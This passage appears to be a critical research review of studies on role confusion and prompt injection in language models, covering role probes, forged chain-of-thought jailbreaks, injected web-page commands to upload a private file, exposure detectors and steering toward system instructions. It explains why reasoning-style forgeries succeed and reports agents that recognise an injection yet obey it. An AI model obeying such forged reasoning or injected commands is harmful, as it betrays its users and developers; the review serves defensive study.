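"Style" covers several features, and Ye and colleagues tested some of them separately. They started with text that imitates gpt-oss-20b's reasoning but arrives in a user message, and had another language model rewrite one feature at a time while preserving the argument:

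| Change to the imitation | CoTness |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% |
| "The user" replaced | 65% |
| Five most typical word pairs replaced | 60% |
| Clipped fragments turned into ordinary sentences | 42% |

Syntax had the largest effect, but replacing one two-word phrase was enough to lower the average by 14 points.

Part of this effect depends on a single space. In gpt-oss-20b's chat template, the reasoning begins immediately after a tag, with no space, so a "The" at the start of the reasoning is a different token from a "The" later in the text, which includes the space before it. Ye and colleagues found that the version without the space strongly raises CoTness, while the version with the space doesn't. A human reader wouldn't notice this difference or call it style, but the probe responds to whatever tends to occur near a reasoning tag, including small side effects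 of the template.

### The same comparison at every layer

Ye and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each layer of all four models and plotted Userness and Assistantness by layer to check whether the tag influences the scores in some layers but not others. The curve for falsely tagged text stays close to the curve for correctly tagged text from the early layers onward. The curve for untagged text often lies between the two.

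One would expect this order if a correct tag raises the score a little and a false tag lowers it a little. Ye and colleagues in one place describe the tags as weak offsets to a dominant style signal, and in another say that the tags' influence vanishes as the model processes the text. The first description fits the curves better.

Each point on these curves comes from a different probe, so the curves can't show whether a single signal persists from layer to layer. Probes at two neighbouring layers could get the same average score by using different parts of the hidden state.

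### Position and the system role

Unlike messages in other roles, system messages nearly always come first. Ye and colleagues suspected that position affects Systemness the way style affects the other scores. The probe's training data used the same starting positions for every role, so any such effect should come from the model.

To test this on gpt-oss-20b, they removed all the tags from 200 conversations and shuffled the turns. They then inserted the model's default system prompt, with its correct tags, at token 100. Systemness should have risen sharply at that point if the tags determined it.

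Systemness was close to 100% for untagged text at the very beginning, then fell almost steadily with position. The real system prompt, at token 100, scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the researchers put the system prompt at the start instead, Systemness still fell quickly with position.

In the gardening conversation, the user's first message had high Userness although it came early. The two results are compatible because the default system prompt came before the conversation, so the user's message wasn't at the start of the input.

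Ye and colleagues conclude that position affects Systemness more than the tag does, but this is hard to reconcile with their first validity check. The neutral training sequences run to about 1,000 tokens, so a probe with high accuracy on such text must give high Systemness to system-tagged words hundreds of tokens from the start. A late position alone therefore can't cancel the tag's effect. Something else about the test must also matter, perhaps the conversational text before the system prompt or the wording of the prompt itself.

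To help identify the cause, researchers could put neutral web text in system tags at token 100, once after shuffled conversation and once after more neutral text. If Systemness were high only after the neutral text, the cause would be the preceding conversation. If it were high in both cases, the wording of the default prompt would be a likelier explanation. Ye and colleagues caution that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways, and leave tests on other models to future work.

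### Positional shortcuts in fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues had already found a similar reliance on position by looking only at behaviour. They were initially sceptical of models trained to respect the instruction hierarchy, because such training usually puts every attack in the user's message, so a model can succeed just by memorising attacks.

To check this, they wrote system messages that told a model when to refuse, followed by user requests that met the condition. They then added a line to either the user's message or the system message telling the model to ignore the constraints. A model that distinguishes the roles should refuse in the first case and be more willing to comply in the second. An unmodified GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the line was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on data built to teach the hierarchy, it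 refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the training had made it less sensitive to the role.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. Each had a task in the system message and a user input that could be read as either material for the task or a separate instruction. For example, the task might be to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user input might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was to classify the question, not answer it.

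The trained model resisted many attacks absent from its training data, but it had learned a shortcut based on the type of task. It followed a user's request to check a sentence's grammar, apparently because similar tasks had appeared in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output stayed largely the same.

Adding swapped examples to the training data removed much of this weakness. The share of correct responses rose from 33% to 96% on attacks from the TensorTrust collection that try to extract the system prompt, and from 33% to 72% on attacks that try to make the model grant access.

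But this retrained model had a second shortcut, the preference for early text that made it fail the password task when general sentences came before the key instruction. The same sentences hurt performance much less when they came after the instruction. Inserting meaningless blank tokens before the instruction also weakened its authority, so the effect didn't depend on the content of the sentences.

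Ye and colleagues present their position result as confirmation of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues proposed. The two findings are consistent, but they come from different models and different measurements. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on data where the key instruction came first, which could have created or strengthened the preference for early text, and observed whether the model obeyed. Ye and colleagues measured Systemness in a model without that fine-tuning. A more direct test would train a role probe on the fine-tuned Llama model and check whether Systemness on the key instruction falls as researchers insert sentences before it.

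Wang and colleagues also tried to make the roles easier to distinguish by changing the position numbers that transformers give to tokens. They left a gap in the numbering between the system and user messages. If the last system token is number 8 and the gap is 512, the first user token becomes number 521 instead of 9. This changes the position number of every user token, not just the tag.

With the original training data, the gap raised correct responses to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma-2-9B, but the score on one other set of attacks fell from 90% to 85% on Llama. Training the tag tokens themselves raised correct responses to the extraction attacks only to 35% and 75%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts because the ordinary prompt format marks the roles too weakly. The small effect of tags on role scores is consistent with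 that.

### One role feature or two overlapping directions

Ye and colleagues explain the retagging results by saying that the model has a single internal feature for each role. On this account, a reasoning tag and reasoning-like style both activate a feature that means "this is my reasoning", and later layers respond to that feature the same way, whichever one activated it.

The alternative is that the model represents tag and style separately, but in directions that aren't perpendicular. A probe fitted to the effect of tags would then also pick up part of the effect of style. Two toy vectors show why the probe can't tell these cases apart. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is the one the probe reads, with positive values indicating reasoning and negative values indicating user text:

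| | Merged feature | Overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a user tag | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Effect of reasoning style | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Reasoning style in user tags | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| What the probe reads | 1 | 1 |

The probe classifies the text as reasoning in both cases. In the second, style mostly affects an entry that the probe doesn't use.

The training data can't prevent this. Using identical text under every tag keeps the probe from learning that style predicts the role, but it doesn't train the probe to cancel out style. A probe trained on reasoning-style text under user tags might have learned to subtract some of the second entry, but neutral web text contains few such cases. The statement by Ye and colleagues that their probes can only detect tags is therefore true of the training labels but not of how the probes respond to new text.

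In a footnote to their paper, Ye and colleagues write that tags and style map to the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections", which leaves room for both explanations. In their write-up, they explain that both project onto the same linear direction, and that style does so more strongly. This accurately describes what a probe measures, but it doesn't imply that the effect of style lies entirely along that direction, or that later layers use that direction.

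The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and an accidental overlap would be as likely to lower the matching score as to raise it. Yet user-style text raised Userness and assistant-style text raised Assistantness in all four models. The models have probably learned to associate each tag with the style that normally follows it.

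The model could have learned to link tags and style without representing who wrote the text. In training, it has to predict reasoning-like words both after a reasoning tag and after several other reasoning-like words. The shared direction could therefore represent the kind of text likely to come next. This would naturally explain CoTness and Assistantness. It explains Userness less well because chat training usually skips predicting user text, although the model also saw plenty of dialogue earlier in training.

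Ye and colleagues point out that role scores predict whether attacks succeed, but a separate style direction could produce the same correlation if style makes a model more likely to comply. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also raises the possibility that such scores partly reflect an attack's wording, length or source.

### How to separate the two explanations

A first step is to train a probe on text in which every style appears under every tag, with the tags as labels. With the overlapping directions in the table, this probe could use the direction (4, −3)/5. The projection onto this direction is −8/5 = −1.6 for the user tag and (12 − 12)/5 = 0 for reasoning style, so the probe's output would depend on the tag but not on the style. With the merged vectors, any direction that picks up the tag also picks up the style.

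*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) applies a similar design to a simpler cue, quotation marks. It trains probes to distinguish instructions from data when either can appear plain or quoted. The strictest test reverses which role is quoted between training and evaluation, so a probe relying on quotation marks would do worse than chance. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on one model and 0.918 on another, while a classifier that used only structural cues scored 0.508. The hidden states therefore contain information about the text's role that doesn't depend on quotation marks. But quotation marks are a much narrower cue than writing style, so the same experiment with reasoning-style and user-style text could turn out differently.

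Even a positive result there would rule out only the strictest version of the merged explanation, in which style leaves no trace in the hidden state except in the merged role feature. A hidden state also represents the text's wording, which the model needs for other purposes. Suppose a model keeps a merged role feature in the first entry and a record of the wording in the second. Reasoning-style text in user tags would again give (1, 4), and the new probe could recover the tag by subtracting the wording.

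The explanations differ in which parts of the hidden state the later layers use to decide how to treat the text. Researchers could test this by changing each part separately. They would first estimate the average effects of a reasoning tag on neutral text and of reasoning style on text with a fixed tag. They would then split the style effect into a part along the tag's direction and a remainder perpendicular to it, which are (3, 0) and (0, 4) in the example.

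If the model has a merged feature, adding (3, 0) to ordinary user text should make the model treat the text as reasoning, for example by acting on its conclusions without questioning them. Adding the remainder, (0, 4), should have no such effect. If the model uses a separate style direction, adding the remainder should change how it treats the text, even though the role probe's reading stays the same. This test should use mean differences rather than the probe's weights, since the two can point in very different directions.

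The effect of style alone is hard to measure. Mogford tried comparing the average hidden states for a model's reasoning with those for paraphrases of it. According to *Steering role confusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this comparison probably includes other differences between the texts, and finding a clean style direction remains an open problem. Paraphrasing also changes word choice and sentence length. Researchers could use several rewriting methods and keep only the part of the difference that all of them share.

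## Testing whether the reading predicts behaviour

If role confusion causes prompt injection, attacks should succeed more often when the injected text scores higher for the role it imitates. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with two sets of attacks, and the success rate rose steeply with the role score in both. Researchers disagree about whether this result shows that role confusion makes the attacks succeed.

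### Success rates by role score

In each attack, text from a low-authority source imitates text from a more trusted one. One kind of attack places text that reads like reasoning beside a harmful request in a user's message. The other places a command to upload a private file in a web page.

For the attacks in user messages, Ye and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and had another language model write forged reasoning for each. They used two versions of each forgery, one in the style of the target model's own reasoning and one that made the same argument in ordinary prose, for a total of 626 attempts. They averaged CoTness over the forged text and divided the attempts into equal groups by score. The success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

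The forgeries in the model's style averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Their Userness was only 3%, even though they were between user tags. The reworded forgeries averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness.

In the agent test, gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained the command. The command was the same in all 1,000 trials, but the researchers each time placed it in one of 212 frames, which attributed it to various sources or to none. They measured Userness on the command alone. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

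Because the scored words were identical in every trial, differences in their Userness must come from the text around them. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames but 100% of the top 5% by Userness. The model apparently represents a command more like user text when the page claims a user wrote it.

In both tests, the researchers scored hidden states from before the model began to respond, so the response can't have affected the scores. But the agent result comes from one command, ten web pages and one model. A different command could easily have a different success rate at the same Userness.

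### A regression on the agent trials

Frames that attribute the command to the user might simply make better attacks, for reasons unrelated to the Userness they produce. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that includes both Userness and the declared source:

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 × (declares user) − 0.64 × (declares tool)

Userness is expressed as a fraction. Each bracket equals 1 if the frame declares that role and 0 otherwise, so both brackets are 0 when the frame declares the assistant role.

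At a Userness of 0.2, the log odds for such a frame are −2.16 + 1.20 = −0.96, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.96), or about 28%. At a Userness of 0.6, the log odds are −2.16 + 3.61 = 1.45, and the predicted rate is about 81%.

An increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. The standard error of the Userness coefficient is 1.30. Ye and colleagues clustered it by frame because trials with the same frame are not independent. It doesn't account for dependence between trials that share one of the ten pages, as many do.

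The paper reports that Userness predicts success even after controlling for the template variant, but the regression controls only for the declared role. Two frames can declare the same role and still differ in punctuation and layout. Those differences can change Userness and also affect success in other ways.

Role scores also have some predictive value when there is no attacker. Ye and colleagues collected 160 prompts in which the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the hidden states and 0.52 for shuffled labels. If the outcomes were evenly split, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.74 would be about 0.66 to 0.82.

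None of these baselines uses information about which instructions conflict. One that does, like the metadata baseline from Balp-Straffon and colleagues, might well match the role scores here.

### Rewording and a possible third factor

Rewording the forged reasoning lowered the attack's average success rate across six models from 61% to 10%, and the rate fell on every model. Since the request and the argument stayed the same, this is good evidence that style affects whether the attack works.

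Partial rewording had smaller effects. Replacing "we" and "us" lowered success from 61% to 58%, replacing "the user" lowered it to 42%, and turning clipped fragments into ordinary sentences lowered it to 26%. Across the six versions of the text, from unchanged to fully reworded, average CoTness and success had a correlation of about 0.99. However, replacing the five most typical word pairs lowered CoTness by five points more than replacing "the user" alone, while success was 42% in both cases.

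A correlation between six averages is easy to overrate. Heavier rewording changes many things at once, so any measure of difference from the original would probably correlate with success too. The source of these success rates is also unclear. Ye and colleagues attribute them to gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere they report more than 80% success for the original forgeries on that model, and the 61% and 10% match the averages over six models.

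The quality of the argument seems to matter little, at least when the text sounds like the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones while keeping the style, and success was 60% with absurd justifications and 63% with plausible ones. This makes it less likely that rewording had its effect simply by making the argument less convincing.

Mogford raised a more serious objection after replicating the attacks on gpt-oss-20b. Style might make the model comply through some other process and raise CoTness as a side effect. For example, a model may have learned that an answer usually follows a clipped, confident argument that a request is allowed. It could then comply without representing the argument as its own reasoning in any meaningful sense, and CoTness would still be higher in the successful attacks.

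If this objection is right, CoTness should predict success poorly among forgeries of the same style. Mogford reports that the probe does lose most of its ability to predict success once style is held fixed.

The pooled result from Ye and colleagues could look much the same even if this were true of their data. Suppose forgeries in the original style always have an 85% chance of success and reworded ones a 10% chance, whatever their CoTness. Sort them all by CoTness into five equal groups. If the lowest two groups contain only reworded forgeries, the middle group an even mix, and the highest two only original ones, the success rates are:

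| Group, by CoTness | Share in the original style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 0% | 10% |
| Middle | 50% | 48% |
| Fourth | 100% | 85% |
| Highest | 100% | 85% |

If the scores of the two versions overlapped more, this step would become a smoother rise. An increase from 9% to 90% therefore doesn't show that CoTness predicts anything beyond which version of the text the model received.

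But Mogford's result is weak evidence against a causal role for CoTness, because the scores vary much less within a style than between styles. Suppose success depended on CoTness, rising evenly from 10% at a score of 20% to 85% at a score of 80%. Each point of CoTness would then add 1.25 percentage points of success. If the original forgeries scored between 70% and 80%, their expected success rates would differ by at most 12.5 percentage points, or two of the 16 harmful requests Mogford used.

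Ye and colleagues have 313 forgeries in each style, so analysing them within each style would be much more informative. They could also create more variation by rewording each forgery to several degrees, then check whether CoTness predicts success among texts reworded to the same degree.

### The instrumental-variable argument

Charles Ye (charlescye) replied to Mogford on LessWrong. He agrees that the probe's directions are probably downstream measurements of the model's role feature, not the vector that controls behaviour. His causal claim is about role confusion itself, so he thinks it isn't refuted if steering along the probe's direction fails to change behaviour.

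Since researchers can't yet manipulate role confusion directly, he compares the agent experiment to an instrumental-variable design in economics. An instrumental variable changes a suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Here the instrument is the frame, the suspected cause is role confusion, and the outcome is whether the agent uploads the file. Userness imperfectly measures role confusion.

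To illustrate how such a design estimates an effect with invented numbers, suppose commands in frames that declare the user role have an average Userness of 0.6 and succeed 50% of the time, while commands in frames that declare the tool role average 0.2 and succeed 10% of the time. Changing the frame from tool to user adds 0.4 to Userness and 40 percentage points to success, so each 0.1 of Userness corresponds to 10 points of success. Ye and colleagues published an ordinary regression instead, but the causal reading of their result depends on similar assumptions.

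Two of these assumptions are well supported. The instrument must change the suspected cause, and the frames clearly change Userness. Trials with different frames must also be otherwise comparable, and randomly sampling the frames and pages ensures this.

The remaining assumption, known as the exclusion restriction, is that the frame affects success only through role confusion. charlescye defends it by considering other explanations for the correlation. Success can't have caused the score, because the model computed the score first. Any third factor would have to vary with real role tags when the text is constant, respond to plain-text claims about the source, and affect whether the model complies. He argues that any realistic factor with these properties is either role identity or a component of it.

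The argument assumes that a single internal factor must have all three properties, but a frame can change two factors at once. For example, a frame that makes the command look like a chat message might raise Userness and also make the command stand out from the rest of the page. If the model complies because the command is prominent, Userness will still predict success, because the frame raises both. This can happen even if prominence doesn't vary with real role tags.

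The published regression allows a partial check of the exclusion restriction. If frames worked only through role confusion, and Userness measured it perfectly, the declared role would make no difference among commands with the same Userness. At a Userness of 0.4, however, the regression predicts these success rates:

| Role declared by the frame | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| User | 75% |
| Assistant | 56% |
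| Tool | 40% |

The differences from the assistant role have p-values of 0.025 for user and 0.043 for tool, so neither is overwhelming evidence on its own. Still, they suggest either that frames affect success in some other way or that Userness misses part of the model's role confusion. The second explanation is quite plausible because Userness comes from one layer and averages over the whole command. If it measures the true cause poorly, some of that cause's effect would be attributed to the declared role.

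The regression therefore can't show whether the exclusion restriction holds. A better test would keep the frame fixed and vary only the surrounding page, with many runs for each combination of frame and page. If pages that raised the command's Userness also raised its success rate, differences between frames couldn't explain the correlation. Pages could introduce their own confounds, but a relationship that appeared both across and within frames would be harder to attribute to a third factor.

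charlescye considers the agent experiment the cleaner of the two. He concedes that rewording changes many properties of a text at once, which makes a confound harder to rule out in the forged-reasoning experiment. He attributes Mogford's within-style result to the need for large variation in CoTness, and calls that experiment "fundamentally more fuzzy".

### Registering an injection without resisting it

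A model could also have accurate information about an attack and comply anyway. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied this by separating exposure to an injection from the model's reaction to it. They ran agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, and labelled a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained an attack, regardless of what the agent did next.

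The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from just before the agent's response, using eight open-weight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They tested the probes on attacks, tasks and system prompts, none of which appeared in training. The best layer of each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the layer on the same test data, but random directions averaged only 0.46 to 0.59.

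The difference between exposure to an attack and resistance to it is clearest with attacks that another language model repeatedly rewrote, keeping only versions that compromised the agent. Without retraining, the probes detected these attacks with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. Both models had a nearly perfect linear signal of exposure, even though these attacks were selected because the model obeyed them.

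In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Dong and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on 634 exposed turns that the probe had flagged. In 47.0% of them, the reasoning explicitly mentioned the risk, but the model still took an action that didn't defend against it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never discussed the risk. Effectively defensive reasoning predicted attack failure with 92.9% precision.

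The same gap appears when the probes have a different target. On Qwen3-8B, exposure probes reached held-out AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed reached 0.825 to 0.891. Part of this difference is probably unavoidable, because Dong and colleagues sampled the agents' responses with some randomness. The same hidden state can therefore lead to success in one run and failure in another, whereas the presence of an attack in the tool result is already fixed.

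The researchers suggest that some models fail to act on the exposure signal, so they built an external defence that does. When the probe's score passes a threshold, software adds a short warning about injections to the start of the model's reasoning. This lowered the success rate of some of the hardest attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 44.0% to 7.0% on gpt-oss-20b.

Most of this protection comes from the warning. Adding it at every turn, without a probe, lowered attack success to 3.6% and 7.0% on the same models. The probe mainly avoided unnecessary warnings on ordinary tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of clean tasks with the probe and 54.3% with constant warnings, while gpt-oss-20b completed 66.8% and 56.0%. The experiment shows that the exposure signal is useful to a developer, but not that the model itself can use it.

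The turns with recognised risk also complicate the claim that prompt injection is a failure of role perception. A model that writes that a tool result looks dangerous and then obeys it seems to have failed to apply the hierarchy. But it might still have represented the suspicious command as user text. Measuring Userness and exposure on the same turns would show how often each failure occurs.

Dong and colleagues took a step in that direction by asking what their probes respond to. They wrote 128 statements about the input, such as one saying that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. For each statement, they inserted a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning and used the probabilities of the options as the model's belief in it. They scored the statement by how well this belief matched both the probe and the true label:

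score = √(|ρ| × γ)

Here ρ is the rank correlation between belief and probe score, and γ is the belief's AUROC for exposure, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 1. For example, a correlation of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.85 (0.7 after rescaling) would give a score of about 0.59.

The statement about a directive in a tool output scored highest on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. Dong and colleagues call this statement closely related to role confusion, but a model could register such a directive because it had identified the text as tool output. On Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the highest-scoring statements were about injected instructions influencing the model's own plans. Attacks on these three models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. The three are also the largest in the study, so greater general ability could explain both their resistance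 and their beliefs.

### Five detectors on the same attacks

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compares a role score with four other internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The comparison uses 2,000 attacks per model, of which 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. A language model judged success by whether the response materially followed the injected instruction. The paper compares both groups of attacks with the same 1,000 template-matched benign prompts.

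The role score in this comparison is Systemness, averaged over up to 16 tokens of the external content. That content is part of the user's message, so a high score means that it resembles text from a higher-ranked role. The agent experiment on gpt-oss-20b instead measured the Userness of a command in tool output.

The attention-based score comes from a method called Attention Tracker. It uses a few attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, chosen because they attend less to the original task under a simple attack. For each head, it measures the attention from the last prompt token to the trusted task and to the external content, then calculates the content's share of the two. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the task and 0.1 to the content, that share is 0.25. The score is the average share over the selected heads.

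The comparison also includes an exposure probe modelled on the one from Dong and colleagues. PIShield is a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, and J-lens checks whether the hidden states make the model more likely to produce attack-related words.

| AUROC against benign prompts | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
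| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Systemness | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Systemness is higher for successful attacks than for failed ones on both models, as one would expect if role confusion helps attacks succeed. The difference in AUROC is substantial on Qwen, at 0.190, but only 0.046 on Gemma. On Gemma, Systemness therefore works more like a general detector of attacks than a predictor of which ones will succeed.

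Attention Tracker has a larger and more consistent gap, at 0.259 on Qwen and 0.251 on Gemma. This makes sense, because a model has to use information from an injected instruction to follow it. Attention could also increase because the external content is longer, since the comparison matches the template but not the length.

PIShield and J-lens, by contrast, are better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Obvious attacks may be easier both for the probe to detect and for the model to reject. J-lens has a near-chance AUROC of 0.519 for successful attacks on Gemma, even though its score uses the first 20 tokens of the response as well as the prompt.

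The exposure probe's position in the table is more surprising because it gives higher scores to successful attacks on both models, even though its training labels ignore whether the agent complies. The researchers trained it on AgentDojo's multi-turn tasks and applied it to single prompts with a different layout, so it may respond to different features there, and its higher scores don't establish that it detects compromise.

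The choice of attacks could also affect the gaps. To increase the number of successes, the researchers replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with adapted versions that worked. The adapted attacks make up about 7% of the successes on Qwen and 41% on Gemma, and they share an added sentence that claims authority for the injected instruction. The Systemness gap is smaller on Gemma, although one would expect such a sentence to raise Systemness. Repeating the analysis without the adapted attacks would show how much they affect each detector's gap.

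All these AUROCs compare attacks with benign prompts, so they don't directly measure how well a score separates successful attacks from failed ones. BASIS, a study the paper cites, tested this with probes on six models. A probe trained to detect injections did so with an AUROC of 1.000, but reached only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on attack success reached 0.953 on the same prediction task.

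Role scores need the same attack-only test, ideally with attention, exposure and attack length in the same regression. If Userness or Systemness still predicted attack success with these controls, role confusion would be a more convincing explanation. If attention accounted for the whole relationship, the result would be ambiguous, because role confusion might work by directing the model's attention to the injected instruction.

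## Steering which instruction wins

Researchers have also tested whether steering can change which instruction a model follows when two conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and raised its compliance with the system message fourfold. In an earlier attempt on the same model, Zeng found a vector that changed the model's answers but didn't make it favour the system message over the user's.

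### Adding a vector or setting a projection

Additive steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + αv

If v has length 1, adding αv to the hidden state h raises its projection onto v by exactly α. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, a hidden state at (2, 1) has a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering adds (1.8, 2.4), which moves the hidden state to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection to 5.

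Projection steering fixes the final projection T instead of the size of the push:

h′ = h + (T − v·h)v

With T = 5, the state at (2, 1) again moves to (3.8, 3.4). A state at (−3, 1) has a projection of −1, so projection steering adds 6v = (3.6, 4.8) and moves it to (0.6, 5.8), where the projection is also 5. Additive steering with α = 3 would raise its projection only to 2. Projection steering also lowers a projection that is above T, so a state that starts at 7 comes down to 5. Neither method changes the part of the hidden state perpendicular to v.

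### Four conflicts on Llama-3.1-8B

Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered on four of their 41 pairs of rules: JSON against plain English, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and "Hello" against "Greetings". Each pair has two arrangements, depending on which rule is in the system message. At each steering setting, they collected 96 answers for each of the eight arrangements, or 768 in total.

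The direction that worked best was an average. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four weight vectors, and rescaled the result to length 1:

v = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄) / ‖θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄‖

They added this direction to the output of layer 12 while the model generated its answer. The compliance rates below count only intact answers, as explained in the next part.

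| Direction | α | System compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| Mean of the four | 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four | 6 | 0.456 |
| Mean of the four | 7 | 0.530 |
| JSON conflict only | 5 | 0.113 |
| List conflict only | 5 | 0.248 |

The four single-conflict directions scored between 0.11 and 0.26. The mass-mean direction separated the two outcomes better than any other direction, but it reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. For the mean of the four, compliance levelled off above α = 7, and repetition became severe at α = 10. Projection steering on a matching scale peaked at 0.522. Its main advantage was more coherent text at extreme strengths.

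### Broken text and miscounted answers

Strong steering can make a model repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit. In one setting, with a single logistic regression fitted to all the conflicts, the checking programs gave a compliance rate of 0.276, but 98.3% of the 768 answers were repetition loops, which leaves about 13 intact answers. The programs counted about 212 answers as following the system instruction, so at least 199 of those were loops. A loop can satisfy a rule against JSON by accident because it is not valid JSON, and it may satisfy a rule against past-tense verbs because it may contain none.

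Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore used a set of rules to judge the quality of each answer and calculated compliance among the intact ones:

genuine SCR = (intact answers that follow only the system's rule) / (all intact answers)

This measure doesn't account for how much text the steering destroys. If only 10 of 100 answers are intact and 8 of them follow the system, the rate is still 0.8. The peak results suggest that the share of intact answers varied between arrangements. Six of the eight arrangements exceeded 0.65, including four at 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67, while the other two stayed near zero. Their equally weighted average would be at least 0.59, but the pooled rate is 0.530. If all these figures come from the same setting, the filter must have removed more answers from the arrangements with high compliance.

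The filter can also miss fluent answers that break the rule, such as the future-tense answer that a checking program counted as present tense. Asked how to save money on a tight budget, the model with α = 5 wrote that "you will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The researchers describe the switch to the future tense as a recurring failure and treat the answer's strange pessimism as another side effect of steering too hard.

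### The arrangements that did not move

Compliance with the system message stayed near zero when that message required JSON and the user asked for plain English. It also stayed near zero when the system message apparently required the past tense and the user asked for the present, judging by the order in which the paper lists the rules. In these cases the steered model kept writing plain English and present-tense prose. When the rules were swapped, compliance reached 0.85 and 0.95. The direction therefore seems to have pushed the model towards plain English and the present tense, regardless of which role required them. The paper's opening illustration shows a steered model switching to valid JSON, so it does not represent the measured results.

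Miscounting the future tense would affect the arrangement that scored 0.95. If every success there were a miscount, and each arrangement had the same number of intact answers, overall compliance would fall from 0.530 to about 0.41, which is still three times the unsteered rate.

Lists and greetings give stronger evidence that steering affected whose rule the model followed. In both arrangements of each pair, the rate exceeded 0.65, so the two rates add up to more than 1.3. With a fixed preference for one output, they would add up to at most 1.

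The difference between the pairs could come from the data used to fit the probes. Llama-3.1-8B rarely follows the system instruction, and may do so mostly when the instruction matches what it would have written anyway. Suppose that, in 100 trials of each arrangement, it follows a plain-English system rule 20 times and a JSON system rule twice. Then 91% of the 22 system-following answers are in plain English, compared with 55% of the user-following ones. A probe fitted to these trials could partly learn to detect that plain English comes next. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) makes this more plausible. It found in three models that strong steering signals come from hidden states where the model is about to produce the target behaviour, and the hidden state at the last prompt token is one of these. Balancing the outcomes within each arrangement would remove this correlation from the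 training data.

Steering in the opposite direction could also help distinguish a push towards the user from a push towards JSON. In one example, the system required plain English, the user required JSON, and α was −5. Steering changed the model's output from a simple JSON object to a more elaborate one, which fits either explanation. If the rules were swapped, a push towards the user should produce plain English, while a push towards JSON should still produce JSON.

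### Why the best separator can steer poorly

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how the mass-mean direction can separate the outcomes well but steer poorly. The average user-following state was (−1, −0.5) and the average system-following state was (1, 0.5). Adding the difference of means to the user-following average gives the system-following average. A push of the same length along the mass-mean direction instead gives about (−0.96, 1.74). The first entry has barely changed, while the second is about six standard deviations beyond the system-following average. If the first entry determines in later layers which instruction the model follows, the push won't change the instruction, but the unusual second entry may still disrupt the text.

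Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means, so a good probe isn't always a poor steering direction. They attribute much of that exception to differences between the texts they used for probing and for steering.

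The mass-mean direction from Balp-Straffon and colleagues is an extreme case because their added constant λ is about 0.0001 times the average within-class variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the same model. The smallest multiple in Sadeghi and Becker's range was 0.001, so the direction's poor steering is not surprising. However, Balp-Straffon and colleagues do not report steering results for the plain difference of means, which would be the obvious comparison for their averaged direction.

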